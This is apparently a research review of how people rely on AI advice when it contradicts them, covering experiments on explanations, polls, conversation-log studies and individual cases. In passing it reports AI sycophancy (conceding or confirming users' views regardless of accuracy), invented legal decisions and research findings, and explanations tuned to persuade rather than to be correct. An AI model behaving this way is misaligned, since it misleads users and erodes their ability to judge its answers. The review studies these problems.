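The first of these results is based on very few cases. The published figures imply that non-experts correctly identified only 6% to 8% of the birds without the AI. The 53 non-experts received wrong advice 318 times in total, but if they were no more accurate on those birds than on the rest, they had started with a correct answer in only about 23 of those cases. In nearly all the others, they had probably been guessing. These birdwatchers fit the description of novices with no confident view, although the procedure Morrison and colleagues describe does not include a confidence rating.

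Non-experts did well to defer to the AI. With its help they were right on 43% to 46% of the birds, close to the AI's own 50%. Experts were right on 46% to 48% without the AI and 55% to 57% with it. Since they did better with the AI than they or the AI did alone, they must have had some ability to choose between its answers and theirs.

But experts also gave up many correct answers. When wrong advice came with three pictures that all showed the species the AI had named, experts kept a correct answer only 29% of the time, compared with 57% when the pictures showed other species. Experts seem to have taken mismatched pictures as a sign that something was wrong, and matching ones as support for the AI's mistake. Mismatched pictures also affected non-experts, but by making them less willing to accept correct advice. Using "definitely" rather than "might be" in the explanation had no detectable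 effect on either group.

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) reanalysed data from the same 136 people and again found that experts were better at keeping correct answers. Because the participants are the same, this does not count as a replication.

### People who overestimate their skill

The studies above compare people by actual skill, but people can also misjudge their skill. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) had 249 online participants answer multiple-choice logical reasoning questions before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right on four of the six questions in each of the two main batches. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the actual scores and divided participants into three groups.

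| First batch | Underestimated their score | Estimated it correctly | Overestimated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switch fraction | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.32 |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who overestimated their score switched less than the others, and the researchers conclude that overestimating one's ability leads to under-reliance. Lu and Yin suspected the opposite problem, over-reliance.

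The last row complicates this conclusion. Overestimators were also the least likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice, so they over-relied as well as under-relied. People who underestimated themselves did best on this measure, even though Lu and Yin's inference might lead one to expect the reverse. (Each person received wrong advice only twice per batch, so individual scores are very rough.)

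The method of grouping people also creates part of the pattern, because poor use of advice lowers a person's score and so makes them more likely to count as overconfident. For example, two participants might each expect to get four questions right. If one rejects good advice and gets three right, while the other accepts it and gets five, the first counts as an overestimator and the second as an underestimator, although they had the same opinion of themselves. Asking people to estimate their ability before the first question would have avoided this problem.

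Some participants then worked through four questions that came with the correct answers and explanations of their mistakes. In the next batch, overestimators became better at keeping correct answers (from 29% to 52%) and underestimators became worse (from 72% to 30%). The researchers suggest that learning their real ability gave underestimators an exaggerated sense of superiority over the AI. These changes could also be due to chance, because groups chosen for unusually good or bad results tend to move back towards the average next time, with or without a lesson. Across all participants, the lesson had no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the second batch.

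Later work is less one-sided. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) notes that people can also under-rely on AI because they underestimate it, even if they judge themselves correctly. It also reports signs that people felt more confident when they adopted the AI's advice than when they kept their own answer, which fits the money game result. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* discusses the 2023 result alongside research by Ma and colleagues, in which people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally. It concludes that people who use AI may be overconfident or underconfident, or may switch between the two depending on the situation.

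### Laypeople using medical chatbots

In all these experiments, the AI gave one answer to a fixed question. Conversations with a chatbot are less structured, and laypeople do not simply adopt what they read. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants read medical scenarios that cast them as the patient, then chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant.

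When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the language models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than people without a chatbot at choosing the level of care, and they did worse at naming conditions. People without a chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant one.

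In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details. Users also left out relevant conditions that the chatbots had suggested. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, and in at least 31 of every 100 conversations, the user saw one but didn't include it in their final answer. On average, the chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, hardly better than a random pick from the chatbot's suggestions.

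Laypeople in this study therefore both missed good advice and followed bad advice. The results may differ from those of the mole experiment because users given several possibilities must choose among them and cannot simply defer. The chatbots also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The chatbots correctly advised one to seek emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room.

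One participant seems to have found a way to test a chatbot without any feedback. This person held back some details of the case, then used them to check the conditions the chatbot suggested, a method that requires no medical training.

Bean and colleagues ran the experiment in 2024, and current models are much more capable. The researchers caution that better models may not help users much if the difficulty lies in the conversation between user and chatbot. The study provides little evidence about confident disagreement, because participants did not record an answer before the chat and rated their confidence only in their final answer. The chatbot may have contradicted many of them, but nobody can tell how often.

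### Skill and confidence in the same experiment

None of these studies meets all three requirements.

| Study | How the researchers determined expertise | Confidence recorded before the advice? | Can confident disagreements be isolated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Mainly by profession or training | Yes, for about half of participants | Probably, but the published results do not separate them |
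| Morrison and colleagues | Bird identification test | No, only a first answer | No |
| *Knowing About Knowing* | Real score compared with participants' own estimate | No, only an estimate after each batch | No |
| Bean and colleagues | Participants' own reports | No, only with the final answer | No |

It is still unknown whether laypeople who are confident and correct give in to wrong advice more often than experts who are equally confident and correct. The effect of feeling inexpert is a separate open question, although an experiment by Wolczynski and colleagues on an AI that sometimes withholds advice does group people by how expert they feel.

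A reanalysis of the skin-disease data could show how often confident laypeople gave up correct answers, but not whether doctors do so less often. About 76 doctors answered before seeing the AI, and each received wrong advice two or three times. Their unaided accuracy was 11.5%, so they would have started with a correct answer in only about 22 of the cases with wrong advice, including those in which they were unsure. A fair comparison needs questions that both groups can often answer correctly and with confidence, such as whether a familiar rash is an allergy, and an AI that sometimes gets those questions wrong.

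## Surveys, usage records and reported cases

Outside of experiments, researchers seldom know what a user believed before seeing an AI's answer, or how sure the user was. Surveys, chat logs and reported cases therefore give a better idea of how often people act on AI answers than of why they do.

### What workers report about their confidence

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The workers shared 936 examples of real tasks and reported thinking critically while using the AI in 59% of them. They also gave three ratings of their confidence, each from 1 to 5.

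| One point more confidence in | Odds of reporting critical thinking multiplied by |
|---|---|
| The AI's ability to do the task | 0.50 |
| One's own ability to do the task without AI | 1.30 |
| One's own ability to evaluate the AI's output | 1.36 |

Suppose a worker rates their confidence in the AI at 5 and in themselves at 2 for one task, and the reverse for another. In the statistical model, these differences combine to give about 17 times higher odds of critical thinking for the second task, with confidence in evaluating the output held constant. This fits the rule about trust and self-confidence from research on industrial automation.

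The workers' written comments are consistent with this. Some doubted their own ability to check grammar or compose a legal letter, and accepted the AI's output by default. In 58 of the 319 surveys, workers mentioned difficulty inspecting AI responses, often because they didn't know the subject. One wrote that in that situation "it's hard to determine whether the AI is giving the correct answer".

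The survey therefore supports one part of Lu and Yin's inference, that people who feel less able examine AI output less. It can't test the part about disagreement, because the confidence ratings apply to whole tasks and the researchers did not ask whether the AI had contradicted anything the worker felt sure of.

The direction of cause is also unclear, since people may rate an AI highly because they seldom look for its mistakes. Some workers had other reasons for not thinking critically. The task was trivial, according to 55 of them, and 44 mentioned a lack of time. One salesperson had a daily quota to meet. "Critical thinking" also covered activities such as rewording a prompt or adjusting the tone of an email, so a worker who reported none had not necessarily over-relied on AI.

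### How often people check AI answers

Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports an online poll from May 2026, weighted to match the US adult population. In it, 15% of Americans said they always check AI answers against another source, and 18% said they do so most of the time. The network presents these figures as low, but a third of Americans have never used a chatbot. If the percentages include them, about half of chatbot users check answers at least most of the time.

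About a quarter of adults had acted on an AI answer in the previous week without checking it elsewhere. The share was 58% among those who use AI several times a day. Daily users were also more likely than other people to say they always check (34%). Heavy users may have more occasions both to check and to skip checking.

Only 16% of adults trusted AI "a lot" to be accurate, which the network calls a paradox given how many people use it. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll with a nationally representative sample, found similar doubts, with 16% of adults thinking chatbots' results are often or always factual and 41% thinking they rarely or never are. But the people who act on AI answers may not be the ones who distrust them. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with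 20% of those who never used it.

In the same report, 61% of university graduates had at least some trust in AI, compared with 41% of people with no education beyond high school. This gives some reason to doubt that people trust AI because they feel they lack expertise, but education is a poor proxy for perceived expertise, and graduates also use AI more.

How people rate their own ability against AI's depends on the task. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 35% of US adults expected to do worse than a chatbot at picking stocks and 16% expected to do better. For predicting the winners of national elections, 25% expected to do worse and 21% better. Around a third were unsure in each case, so many people may have no settled view of who is better.

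Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that a quarter of Americans use chatbots to diagnose symptoms. Some of them cannot easily check the answer with a professional. Gallup reports that among recent users of AI health information, 14% turned to it because they could not pay for a doctor's visit and 16% because they could not access a provider.

KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that most people who use AI or social media feel able to tell true health information from false, and suggests that this may be why few of them verify it. The survey of workers, by contrast, found more scrutiny among those with more self-confidence. Both findings could be true, because knowing how to do a task helps people find mistakes, while people who believe they can spot a falsehood on sight see little need to check elsewhere.

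None of these polling figures comes from a question about disagreement. Someone who acted on a chatbot's answer without checking it may have had no prior opinion, already agreed with it, or abandoned a different opinion.

### What conversation logs can record

Usage logs don't depend on people's memories. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from about a week in December 2025. The researchers, two of them from Anthropic, looked for what they call disempowerment, meaning AI use that leads people to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that aren't authentically theirs, or act against their values. To protect privacy, they had one Claude model filter out irrelevant conversations and another grade the rest on a four-level scale, from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the grades fell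 within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard with only four levels.

A severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) and health (about 5%) than in those about software (under 1%).

The researchers also found signs that harm had occurred. Users appeared to have adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot, and others may never realise that anything went wrong.

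Users seldom pushed back in the conversations graded as moderate or severe. More often, they asked for a verdict or an instruction and accepted it. Claude most often risked distorting beliefs by enthusiastically confirming what users already thought, so alarm at disagreement could not have protected them.

One group of about 50 cases comes closer to the problem that Lu and Yin describe. These users had sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted or coached, and many regretted it immediately. The researchers give "I should have listened to my own intuition" as one typical phrase. A user who says this may have felt that the message was wrong but deferred to Claude anyway. However, users said this after the message had gone badly, when people can easily remember a faint doubt as a firm conviction. Users whose messages went well despite their doubts had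 no reason to write back and say so.

Sharma and colleagues also found that, among conversations with at least a moderate risk, signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority, for instance by telling it "you know better than me". This fits the idea that people who rate their own judgement below the AI's are more likely to over-rely on it. Another possible explanation is that people in a crisis both defer more and act more rashly. Users approved of the risky conversations more often than of conversations in general, so their ratings could not be used as a warning of risk.

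A smaller study, Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026), looked directly at whether users question what they are told. Researchers used Claude to search for 11 behaviours in 9,830 conversations with several exchanges each, all from one week in January 2026. In 86% of them, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Those conversations were 5.6 times as likely as the others to include a user questioning Claude's reasoning.

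When Claude produced work such as a document or a piece of code, users were less likely to check facts (by 3.7 percentage points) or to ask Claude to explain its reasoning (by 3.1 points). Polished work may discourage questions, but Anthropic points out that people may check it outside the conversation, by testing the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Asking for an explanation is also different from disagreeing, because a user with no opinion might ask out of curiosity and one who is certain that Claude is wrong might not bother.

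Logs have the same limitation whenever a user stays silent. Suppose a chatbot contradicts 100 people about something they were sure of. Ten type an objection, 50 follow the advice, and 40 close the window unconvinced. The log would contain the same ten objections if all the other 90 had followed the advice.

A log can still capture a confident disagreement if the user types their own answer first and makes clear how sure they are. Researchers could collect conversations in which the AI then contradicts the user, and classify the user's replies. Neither of these studies did that. Such a sample would include only people who tell a chatbot their opinions, and they may be less deferential than most.

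### When the model gives way

When users do object, the model may change its answer. Sharma and colleagues note that training models on human feedback can encourage sycophancy, in which a model puts agreement or flattery ahead of accuracy. A sycophantic model may apologise and adopt the user's view whether or not the user is right, which ends the disagreement without establishing which answer was correct.

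What the user can learn from the model's retreat depends on how selective it is. Retreat multiplies the odds that the original answer was wrong by

$$\frac{P(\text{model gives way} \mid \text{its answer was wrong})}{P(\text{model gives way} \mid \text{its answer was right})}.$$

If the model concedes 90% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the ratio is 1 and the user learns nothing from the concession. If it concedes 90% of the time when wrong and 30% when right, the ratio is 3, and a user who thought the two answers equally likely should be 75% sure of their own after it concedes.

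A user who doesn't know this may wrongly conclude from an apology that their answer has been confirmed and that the model is good at recognising mistakes. If they count the case as an agreement, they will also overestimate the model's accuracy.

Researchers who read logs face a similar difficulty. When a user objects and the model changes its answer, the change may correct an error or introduce one, and only someone who knows the right answer can tell which.

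Models don't always change their answers when users disagree. One of the workers in Lee and colleagues' survey asked for a different fix to an error in his code, and the AI kept recommending the same wrong one. He could run the code and see that it failed, but a patient who disputes a diagnosis usually has no such way to check it.

### Individual cases

Individual cases sometimes record what a person believed before receiving the advice. In *Harber v HMRC* (2023), a woman without a lawyer appealed to a British tax tribunal against a penalty of about £3,265. She submitted summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers had won with similar arguments, but an AI system had invented all nine. She said that a friend in a solicitor's office had supplied them, and the tribunal accepted that she did not know they were false or how to check them. The invented decisions supported her case, and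 nothing in the judgment suggests that they contradicted what she already believed about the law.

In *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk describe a 60-year-old man who decided to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide for three months and was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors never saw the conversation, so what ChatGPT told him is uncertain. They report that he had studied nutrition at college. He may have felt quite knowledgeable, and the advice helped him carry out a plan he already had.

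In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, the academic Sam Illingworth (2026) recounts asking Claude to summarise a paper he had co-written about poetry workshops on environmental change. The summary included the claim that the paper proved poetry boosts memory by 27%, but the study had not looked at memory and contained no such figure. Illingworth was highly confident that the claim was wrong and rejected it immediately. He now asks for the original source every time he uses an AI answer. He adds that he would have had no way to spot the error in a summary of somebody else's paper.

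Lu and Yin fear that some novices do not react as he did, but he knew the paper as well as anyone could. The other two needed something to contradict them, and apparently nothing did until a tribunal or a hospital became involved. Three cases can't show which pattern is more common. Errors also tend to become public only when somebody can detect them, so cases nobody could detect are largely missing from the record.

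### How much harm, and from what cause

Estimates of scale differ greatly between polls and usage logs. The quarter of American adults who acted on an unchecked answer in a single week number in the tens of millions, but most of them may have received good advice. Sharma and colleagues found far lower rates of visible harm. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume they use for illustration, those rates would still mean about 48,000 conversations a day with signs of distorted beliefs and 18,000 with signs of actions out of line with users' own values. These figures cover much besides over-reliance, including delusions that a chatbot encouraged, and they come from users of one company's product.

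Neither number can be used to estimate the harm caused when people react too weakly to an AI that contradicts an answer they are sure of. Suppose 100 people act on an AI's answer without checking it, and ten of the answers are wrong. Perhaps three of those ten people had the right answer to begin with, and one of the three was sure of it. Only that one person could have avoided the error by reacting more strongly to the disagreement. The polls measure how many people act without checking, but the other numbers in this example are invented because nobody has measured them outside experiments.

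Pollsters could begin to fill the gap by asking people whether a chatbot has recently contradicted something they were sure of, what they did about it, and whether they later learned the correct answer. The answers would be imperfect because people probably remember catching a chatbot's mistake better than they remember changing their minds.

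## Tests of explanations, including help given only at a disagreement

When a model contradicts an answer the user feels sure of, the software could explain the model's reasoning before the user decides. Lu and Yin suggested this in 2021 but did not test it. They hoped an explanation would show people why the model disagrees with them and "mitigate the potential negative impact such disagreement brings about".

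The negative impact Lu and Yin had in mind was that people would reject a good model, not that they would over-rely on it. Their suggestion comes from a passage about models that complement people by being right where people tend to be wrong. Such a model is useful because it disagrees with its users, but users without feedback may take the disagreements for mistakes and stop relying on it. Lu and Yin suggest that designers could build expert knowledge into the model, so that it agrees more often with people who are both confident and right, or explain the model's decision when it contradicts a confident user.

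Earlier in the paper, Lu and Yin worry about over-reliance among people who feel they lack expertise. An explanation that only made the model more persuasive would make over-reliance more common. They do warn designers against nudging people into "blindly relying on the AI". To protect people who over-rely, an explanation has to make wrong advice easier to reject.

### How the trigger would work

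Lu and Yin describe their idea in a single sentence. A working version could build on the judge-advisor procedure:

1. The user answers a question and states how sure they are.
2. The software compares the user's answer with the model's.
3. If the answers differ and the user's confidence is above a threshold, say 90%, the software shows the model's answer with an explanation.
4. In all other cases, it shows the model's answer alone.
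5. The user gives a final answer.

The threshold applies to users' stated confidence, not their accuracy. Suppose the two users from the section on theory, who are right 60% and 90% of the time when they feel confident, both say they are more than 90% sure. With a model that is right 80% of the time, the weaker user would see 132 explanations over 300 such answers, 96 for right advice and 36 for wrong advice. The stronger user would see 78 explanations, 24 for right advice and 54 for wrong advice.

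Suppose both users adopt the model's answer in 40% of disagreements without an explanation and in 60% with one, whether or not the model is right. With explanations, the weaker user corrects about 19 more mistakes but gives up about 7 more right answers, a net gain of 12. The stronger user corrects about 5 more mistakes but gives up about 11 more right answers, a net loss of 6.

In general, let $d_R$ be the amount by which an explanation raises adoption of right advice, and $d_W$ the amount by which it raises adoption of wrong advice. Over $N$ confident answers, the number of right final answers changes by

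$$N\left[(1-c)\,m\,d_R - c\,(1-m)\,d_W\right].$$

If $d_R$ and $d_W$ are equal, this reduces to $N d\,(m-c)$, so an explanation that is equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong helps only users whose confident answers are less accurate than the model's. To help the stronger user in the example, an explanation must raise adoption of right advice more than 2.25 times (54/24) as much as it raises adoption of wrong advice. An explanation that made people reject wrong advice more often, without changing their response to right advice, would help both users.

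Software without a record of users' past accuracy can't tell these two users apart, because both report the same confidence. The benefit of explanations then depends on how well they help users tell right advice from wrong, so an experiment is informative only if it reports how explanations affect reliance on right and wrong advice separately.

### Advice shown only at a disagreement

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested showing an AI's answer only at a disagreement, without an explanation. They asked 86 people whether two photographs showed the same man. Each person judged 40 pairs alone, 40 with the AI's answer visible from the start, and 40 in which the AI's answer appeared only if it contradicted the one they had just given. Confidence did not affect whether the answer appeared. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. Participants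 knew it could be wrong, but not how often, and the researchers told them that a contradiction did not necessarily mean they had made a mistake.

People handled these disagreements quite well. They adopted the AI's answer in 59% of the disagreements where it was right and in 16% of those where it was wrong. The published figures imply that their first answers were right about 88% of the time. Their final accuracy was 93.2%, which was slightly better than the AI's alone and not significantly different from their accuracy when they saw the advice from the start.

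Kokje and colleagues conclude that people followed the AI less when its advice appeared only after their own answer contradicted it, and that delaying advice can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. For this experiment, that conclusion depends on counting only the cases in which people saw advice, rather than every judgement. People whose advice was delayed had already disagreed with the AI in all of those cases, whereas people who saw every answer from the start would have agreed with most of them anyway.

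| Share of all judgements | Advice from the start | Advice only at a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person's final answer wrong | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| AI wrong, person saw its answer and gave the same one | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| AI wrong, person made the same mistake without seeing its answer | – | 1.92% |

With the trigger, people's final answers matched the AI's more often, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Accuracy was therefore significantly higher with the trigger where the AI was right and significantly lower where it was wrong. The second result is based on few cases, because the AI was wrong in only about 258 judgements under each arrangement. People gave its wrong answer in about 97 of them with the trigger (2.82% of all judgements) and 73 without (2.12%).

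Any trigger based on disagreement misses the mistakes that the user and the AI share. The last row of the table shows that the participant had made the same mistake on about a quarter of the pairs that the AI got wrong, so no contradiction appeared.

Each time the advice contradicted them, participants rated their confidence in their final decision. They were more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they rejected right advice. This suggests that explaining only when users are confident would select disagreements in which they are right more often than usual, where a merely persuasive explanation does the most harm. However, participants gave these ratings after seeing the advice, and a system that uses confidence to decide when to explain would need ratings from before it.

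In another of their experiments, 77 people always saw the AI's answer and could press a key to see its similarity score for the two faces, as a percentage. They asked for the score on about 13% of pairs and then followed the AI less often, even when it was right. Kokje and colleagues think people asked when they already doubted the AI, and the score did not change their minds. The score gave them little to check, since a similarity of 25% does not show which features differ. It may not have caused the lower reliance, because people chose when to see it.

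### Explanations after people have given their own answer

The visual-puzzle experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* comes closer to what Lu and Yin proposed. The 27 students saw the AI's choice and revised their answers, then saw an explanation and could revise again. The explanation was either a few lines of reasoning from the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heat map of the areas that had most influenced a different model.

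The explanations did not improve accuracy in the 206 disagreements. Where the AI was right, students' accuracy went from 64.8% before the explanation to 62.0% after it. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after. But across all the puzzles, average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation, a small but statistically significant increase.

The experiment had so few students that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The students also saw each explanation just after deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, and people may be harder to persuade when they have just made a decision than when an answer and its explanation arrive together. The explanations followed every puzzle, whether or not the student had disagreed or felt sure.

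A larger experiment found strong effects in both directions. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, gave 257 Chinese medical students 15 clinical cases each. For each case, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw GPT-4o's advice, and divided the points again. The advice was right 73.4% of the time. Half the students saw reasons with the advice, such as a list of the symptoms that supported the diagnosis. The payment rule rewarded students for stating their true beliefs.

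The paper is a working draft and gives several versions of its main result. According to the abstract, explanations raised accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.6 when it was wrong. The results table gives 6.3 and 4.9. "Accuracy" here means the number of points students put on the correct diagnosis. In every version, explanations helped when the advice was right, hurt when it was wrong, and helped slightly overall because the AI was usually right. The skin-disease study found the same pattern with written explanations for laypeople.

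The effects were much larger when the student and the AI disagreed.

| Student's first diagnosis | AI's advice | Points on the correct diagnosis before advice | After advice alone | After advice with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 8.4 | 74.6 | 88.4 |
| Right | Wrong | 79.9 | 35.7 | 21.3 |

Explanations added 13.8 points in the first row and took away 14.4 in the second, so they persuaded students about equally whether the AI was right or wrong. If we treat these figures as changes in how often people adopt advice, explanations would gain the weaker user in the worked example about 8 right answers and lose the stronger user between 4 and 5.

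The second row is some of the best evidence that people with a well-founded, confident answer defer to AI too easily. These students had put an average of 80 of their 100 points on the correct diagnosis, and that average fell by more than half when the AI contradicted them, even when it gave no explanation.

Some drop was reasonable, and we can calculate roughly how much. Khanna and colleagues assume in their own benchmark that the AI is right 73% of the time and that its mistakes fall equally on the other four diagnoses, so each gets 6.75%. Suppose a student has 80 points on one diagnosis and the other 20 spread evenly. After the AI recommends one of the others, the student should still have about 54 points on the first. The lowest defensible figure comes from assuming that all 20 of the other points were already on the AI's choice:

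$$\frac{0.80 \times 0.0675}{0.80 \times 0.0675 + 0.20 \times 0.73} \approx 0.27.$$

The average of 35.7 after advice alone is therefore low but defensible, while 21.3 after an explanation is below the minimum. Some students were more than 80% sure and others less, but allowing for this only raises the minimum. A student could still have had a reason to go lower if the explanation mentioned a symptom the student had overlooked. The student might also have believed that the AI was 90% accurate, which would lower the minimum to 10 points.

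The students were in their fourth to sixth year of medical training, and the experiment does not show whether they felt inexpert. The draft compares groups by skill and by confidence, with confidence measured by how heavily students concentrated their points. Skilled students with low confidence seem closest to people who underrate themselves, and explanations of wrong advice hurt their performance the most, by 12.4 points. However, the effect of explaining wrong advice did not differ statistically significantly between the groups, so this pattern may be due to chance.

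Khanna and colleagues also estimate that showing explanations only when the AI's confidence exceeds 85% would raise accuracy by 3.8 points, compared with 3.2 for always showing them. This estimate comes from a simulation based on their data and assumes that the AI is right in 91% of the cases where it is that confident. Users would still see explanations for wrong answers when the AI's confidence was above 85%.

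### Explanations timed by trust

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, used the user's trust to decide when to give help. Laypeople answered 30 science questions each and doctors diagnosed 30 patients. They answered before and after seeing a simulated AI's answer, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. The researchers first confirmed that trust affected decisions at the next disagreement. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% otherwise. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

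The software then gave people with low trust (4 or below) a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. People with high trust (above 8) got a counter-explanation, which kept the AI's recommendation but gave one or two reasons why it might be wrong. GPT-4o wrote both kinds.

Supporting explanations and counter-explanations both worked in the situations they were designed for. When people disagreed with the AI and had low trust in it, supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on whether the AI overstated its confidence. Counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10% to 23% when people disagreed with the AI despite high trust in it. Final decisions improved in both cases. When people saw supporting explanations every time, the explanations worked less well, and in the diagnosis task they made doctors less accurate than having no explanations.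 Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who see many misleading explanations stop believing any of them.

These results support Lu and Yin's proposal for its original purpose of keeping people from rejecting good advice, since supporting explanations did this for some people. They also suggest that the users Lu and Yin worry about, who are not alarmed enough by a confident disagreement, need explanations that argue against the AI's advice. Showing a supporting explanation at every confident disagreement would treat both groups the same way.

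These results call for caution because each group had only 20 doctors or 30 laypeople. Supporting explanations came with a compulsory 15-second wait, which may account for some of their effect. Explanations early in the session could also change which people still reported low or high trust later, so the groups were not strictly comparable at those trust levels. Most importantly, participants learned the right answer after every question, so their trust reflected how well the AI had performed. Without feedback, a low trust rating may only mean that the AI has often contradicted the user.

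The same data could provide a more direct test, because participants rated their confidence in their own answer, from "not confident" to "very confident", before seeing the AI's. A reanalysis could check whether supporting explanations and counter-explanations had the same effects in disagreements where participants had been very confident.

### When explanations help people tell right from wrong

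Explanations can help people accept right advice and reject wrong advice. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. ChatGPT-5 had answered six correctly and four incorrectly. Four groups of 20 students each saw its answers in a different form.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Chose the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
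|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| The AI's own explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| An expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| The AI's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Students who read the AI's explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They were also the group most likely to find the right answer when the AI was wrong, even though the explanations they read in those cases supported the wrong one. This pattern would help both users in the worked example.

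The evidence is stronger for overall accuracy than for the rejection of wrong advice. Each group gave only 80 answers to questions the AI got wrong, so the 27.5% and 47.5% in the table are 22 and 38 right answers. Cohen and colleagues report a significant difference among the four groups in how often they recovered from the AI's mistakes, but they don't report a direct comparison of these two groups. The test statistics for recovery and overall accuracy are identical, so one may be a copying error. The students also gave no answer of their own before seeing the AI's, so nobody can tell which students had disagreed with it.

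By contrast, in an experiment with 100 students solving visual puzzles, no kind of extra information worked significantly better than showing the AI's answer alone. When the AI was wrong, students who saw written explanations gave the right answer only 16% of the time. Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit written arguments because the reader can check each step against the text of the question. To check a sentence about a pattern of shapes, the reader must first turn it back into a picture. But the AI models and the quality of the explanations also differed between the two tasks, so the form of the problem may not be the cause of the difference.

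An explanation can help a reader find a mistake in an AI's answer. In a trivia tournament described in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), a team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and answered nitrogen. One AI teammate answered carbon, with 93% confidence. Its explanation used the right method but made an arithmetic mistake. Boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9, so the midpoint is element 7, which is nitrogen. Anyone who followed the explanation could find the mistake, but the answer and confidence score alone would only have given the team a reason to doubt itself. A second AI agreed with the team, which kept its answer.

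The tournament involved 23 experienced trivia players in nine teams. On most questions with AI advice, the team agreed on an answer, saw the answers, confidence scores and explanations of two AI teammates, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the explanations cited specific clues from the question.

Gor and colleagues then compared the features of explanations that indicated a correct answer with those that led players to choose it. The best indicators of correctness were signs that the AI had understood the question and reasoned coherently. Players were drawn more to quotations and to wording that resembled the question. Only evidence from the question ranked among the top six features on both lists. An AI trained to sound convincing could therefore learn to quote the question without reasoning any better.

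Players may also have paid less attention to explanations than these comparisons suggest. When teams revised an answer, the researchers judged from recordings that the reason was the explanation in only 4.4% of cases and agreement between the two AIs in 54.8%. The study was observational, so questions with obvious clues may have produced both better explanations and better decisions. The players were also experts, and a novice may not know whether a quotation from the question supports the answer.

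Even an accurate explanation can mislead. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students interpreted chest X-rays with an AI's advice and either one of three kinds of explanation or none. Explanations improved their performance when right advice came with correct statements and wrong advice came with faulty ones. A correct explanation attached to wrong advice led people to agree with that advice. For example, an AI might correctly describe a shadow on the lung but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and a reader who finds the description accurate might then trust the diagnosis as well.

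*Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that people rate explanations as better and more helpful when the AI's answer is right, and that participants who trusted the AI more performed worse. It also points out that a credible explanation can lead people to accept a wrong answer, while a poor one can expose the error. Better-written explanations may therefore remove one of the few warnings a novice can notice.

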